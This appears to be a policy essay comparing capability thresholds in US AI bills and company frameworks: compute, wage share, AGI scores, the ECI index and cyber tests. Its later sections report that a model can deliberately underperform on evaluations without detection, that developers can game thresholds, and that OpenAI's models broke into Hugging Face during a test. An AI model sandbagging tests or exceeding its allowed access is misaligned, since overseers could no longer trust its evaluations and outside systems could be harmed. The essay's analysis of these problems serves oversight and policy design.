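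*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals Congress is considering that would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet safety standards.

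The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". To enforce such a limit, regulators would need something like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). After six months, growth of 14 points a year and growth of 28 would differ by 7 points. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval alone is 6.5 points wide, so regulators might need longer to prove that a company had broken the limit.

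The table sorts the main rules by what they measure. The FRONTIER Act entries refer to the text introduced in July, and a dash means the measure has no major role.

| Rule | Specific dangers | General capability | Training compute | Economic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Main basis | Pace of new models | – | Help to AI researchers |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Main basis | Helps decide when to retest | – | – |
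| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers must assess them | – | 10^25 operations | – |
| California's SB 53 | Developers describe how they manage them | – | 10^26 operations | Developer's revenue |
| FRONTIER Act | Included in the definition of catastrophic risk | – | 10^26 operations | Developer's revenue and spending |

In the laws and bills, economic value refers to the size of the developer, not to the work AI could do. Revenue thresholds spare small companies the cost of compliance. Revenue is much easier to check than a wage share, but it doesn't measure AI capability.

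The rules also set different thresholds for catastrophic harm. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) includes risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's dollar threshold for severe harm is over a hundred times as high. A test built for one standard could therefore give the wrong answer under the other, even if it measured the model's ability perfectly.

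### Definitions of superintelligence

None of these laws or bills defines advanced AI by the share of economically valuable work it can do. OpenAI's charter does, but it is a company document. The proposal closest to a labor measure concerns AI research. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill that would let federal evaluators ask developers how much AI-driven development they complete without human review.

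One bill does use cognitive ability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence in September, as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover any system that at least equals people in "cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

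The first part of the definition needs a clearer standard. GPT-5 already received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing in the AGI score, so a prosecutor could argue that models people use every day match humans across "a broad range" of tasks. A defense lawyer could point to GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage. Breaking the law could lead to up to 20 years in prison, so people would need to know in advance which argument a court would accept.

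The percentile method that Burnell and colleagues proposed could make the definition more precise. Congress could, for example, set the threshold at outperforming the median adult on all ten faculties. But several of those faculties still lack good tests, and a system could meet the bill's second condition without matching people at everything.

### Four thresholds and three systems

Suppose a government had to choose one threshold for requiring stronger safeguards. Four possibilities are:

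- **Wage share:** AI can do work that earns 20% of US wages, with weights fixed at 2025 pay.
- **AGI score:** the model scores at least 80%.
- **General index:** the model's ECI is at least 160, which is 10 points above GPT-5.
- **Direct test:** the model exploits at least 10% of the known software flaws in ExploitGym.

The table applies them to Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and a biological design model of the kind researchers have used to write virus genomes.

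| Threshold | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | Biological design model | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage share of 20% | Unknown | Unknown | Missed (under 0.4%) | GPT-4, if exposure ratings count |
| AGI score of 80% | Unknown | Unknown | Missed (probably near 0%) | Unknown |
| ECI of 160 | Unknown | Caught (169) | Missed (no meaningful score) | No clear case |
| 10% on ExploitGym | Caught (17%) | Caught (42%) | Missed (can't take the test) | GPT-5.6 Sol, if the response is a halt |

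OpenAI published dozens of test results when it launched Astra, but no wage share or AGI score. Estimates for AI in general vary too widely to settle the wage share. Chopra and colleagues estimated 11.7% of wages, Acemoglu's calculation used about 20%, and Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimated 40.2% of working time. Depending on the method, AI could therefore be well below a 20% threshold or already far above it.

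If exposure ratings count, the 2023 ratings might have met this threshold when GPT-4 was current, years before any model received a Critical rating. If only finished work counts, models might still not have met it. Claude Fable 5, which came out after Mythos Preview and is the best model on the Remote Labor Index, completed 15.8% of the projects.

Whether a model reaches an AGI score of 80% would depend heavily on its memory and speed, which account for 29 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked. A model with full marks for reasoning, vision and hearing that matched GPT-5 on everything else would score only 70%. An attacker can make up for a model's poor memory with notes and files, so an 80% threshold could miss a system that was already dangerous.

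The ECI does better, since Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Astra all score above 160 and all three exploit more than a quarter of the flaws in ExploitGym. But choosing 160 takes hindsight, because nothing in the index marks that level as dangerous. A threshold of 168 would have caught Astra based on its October score of 169 but missed it based on its earlier score of 166. That uncertainty is acceptable for deciding whether to test a model, but not for deciding whether a company may release it.

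The cyber test would have flagged both general models, although ExploitGym was not yet public when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The test also shows a conflict between the two jobs. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 30% of the flaws, more than Mythos Preview, but OpenAI rated it High rather than Critical. A 40% threshold would not have flagged Sol, but it would also not have flagged Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

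Different test software may explain part of this, and the two companies use different safety policies. The danger from a given ability can also fall as defenders fix software and developers improve safeguards. A single test score is therefore better used to start an assessment than to decide its outcome.

All four thresholds miss the biological design model. A compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations would probably miss it too, because biological design models are usually much smaller than the leading language models. A direct test of biological design might catch it, if someone had decided to test such models.

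### Ways to stay below a threshold

A developer could lower a model's AGI score by up to 10 points by leaving out speech and hearing, without making the model any worse at hacking. A developer could also keep a model below a threshold on a general index by reporting only its lower scores or delaying some tests until after release. A specialized model might stay below the threshold without any deception.

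If a threshold uses wage share, a developer can argue about what counts as doing a task. It might count every task that AI speeds up when it talks to investors, but only tasks that AI completes alone when it reports to regulators. A threshold based on real projects would be harder to manipulate, as long as the projects stayed secret and people, not AI judges, graded the work.

Compute thresholds encourage developers to get more ability from less training. One method is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the March amendments removed that provision. Revenue thresholds can miss well-funded developers. *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet* points to Safe Superintelligence, which has over $3 billion in funding and no revenue. Under one draft bill, the company could train a very large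 model without having to tell anyone unless it released the model.

Direct tests depend on the model and its developer making a real effort. A developer could use weak software, give the model too little time or train it to fail a familiar test. Astra can also underperform on purpose without being caught, at least when told to. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for a "conservative upper bound" on ability if testers can't overcome this problem. Testers would have to assume that the model is as capable as the evidence allows, which makes false alarms more likely.

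### How quickly thresholds go out of date

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in about two years. A law with a fixed limit of 10^26 would then miss new models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover. As large training runs become common, it would also cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier.

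LawAI warned in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that fixed numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete. But California lawmakers made the state's own threshold harder to change by removing the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). A U.S. Senate bill would require both houses of Congress to approve any new definition (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

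LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a compromise in which Congress can put a broad definition in the law and let an agency issue a more detailed one and update it as the technology changes. This gives the agency more power, but Congress doesn't have to pass a new law whenever training becomes more efficient.

A fixed ECI threshold would also become outdated quickly. At the current pace of 14 points a year, the best models would take less than nine months to pass a threshold set 10 points above today's leader. A rule for when to test would last longer if it were based on improvement. A developer might repeat its dangerous-capability tests whenever its best model gained 5 points, which would happen about every four months at that pace. Errors in the index can be larger than 5 points, so the rule should also set a maximum time between tests.

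Direct tests need to be updated with new material. For example, OpenAI had to rebuild ExploitBench with more recent flaws to test Astra. A wage-share threshold goes out of date more slowly, because the mix of jobs in an economy changes less from year to year than AI does, but this is little help if people can't agree on whether AI has reached the threshold.

### Who can measure a model before release

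Training compute is the only one of these measures that a developer can know before a model exists, so it is useful for deciding which projects to watch. However, it is a weak indicator of specific dangers.

| Measure | When a developer could use it | What an outside tester would need |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | The developer's records |
| Direct test of a danger | During training | Access to the model without its safety filters |
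| ECI or AGI score | During training | Access to the model and private test questions |
| Wage share, from real projects | During training | Access to the model and people to grade its work |
| Wage share, from actual use | After release | Usage records or a survey |

A wage measure based on use would have been almost useless for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic never released the model to the public and most workers could not use it. The more a developer restricts access to a dangerous model, the lower the model scores on this measure.

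Developers could test models on real projects earlier. At the $150 limit per project, running a model on all 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index would cost at most $36,000, plus pay for human graders, which a leading developer could afford. But the results would provide little evidence of whether the model could attack computer networks.

Outside testers also need staff and equipment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to test before release will be effective only if the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can keep up with new models. It suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

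Even testing before release can come too late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had bought access to them. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before companies use a model internally, which addresses this problem better than a rule covering only public release. But Hashim and colleagues note that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, although emergency powers to halt development would start almost immediately. At the recent pace, the best ECI score would rise by 21 points in those 18 months, almost as much as it rose from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2.

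### Where a wage-based trigger fits

Anthropic's 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes separate plans to governments for safety and economic preparation. The safety plan would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a company like Safe Superintelligence once it spent that much, even if it had no revenue.

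The safety plan addresses biological risk, cyber risk, loss of control and automated research. Developers would have to test their models, publish the results and hire independent evaluators, and the government could block or deter dangerous releases. The economic plan aims to prepare workers and spread the benefits of AI. Anthropic has an interest in the rules that governments choose, but separating the two plans makes sense because a model can be dangerous without threatening many jobs, and vice versa.

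A draft law in Congress makes a similar distinction, with separate titles for frontier AI and the workforce, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft would also require disclosure of mass layoffs related to AI.

Information that arrives after release is more useful for employment policy than for preventing a cyberattack. Most job losses from AI come after employers adopt it, and a government can increase unemployment benefits or pay for retraining as those losses occur. If the warning proves false, the government can reverse the policy. Layoff reports alone would miss employers that stop hiring young workers without dismissing anyone, so a government should also track hiring and AI use in exposed occupations.

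A threshold that triggers help for workers would work better if it were set for each occupation rather than for the whole economy. If AI learned to do all the work of human resources specialists, the national wage share would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points, but nearly everyone in that occupation might need help. A national threshold of 20% could delay that help for years.

The labor share, meaning workers' share of income, is a better trigger for income policy than the wage share of tasks, which can rise while the labor share stays the same. A fall in the labor share would be a more direct reason to consider a universal income or higher taxes on capital, though a government would still have to work out how much of the fall AI caused.

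Protecting people's bargaining power requires an earlier threshold, because they may lose leverage as soon as AI can replace them. A government or an independent body could use the wage-share measure to decide when to review ownership, taxation and political rights. It would also need to watch jobs that matter more for power than for wages, such as policing and military service.

Wage share can also help with safety planning over several years. In Davidson's model, AI that can do 20% of cognitive work arrives about three years before AI that can do all of it. A credible estimate near 20% would be a good reason to train government testers and pass laws that need 18 months to take effect, but it would not show which of next month's models needs stronger safeguards.
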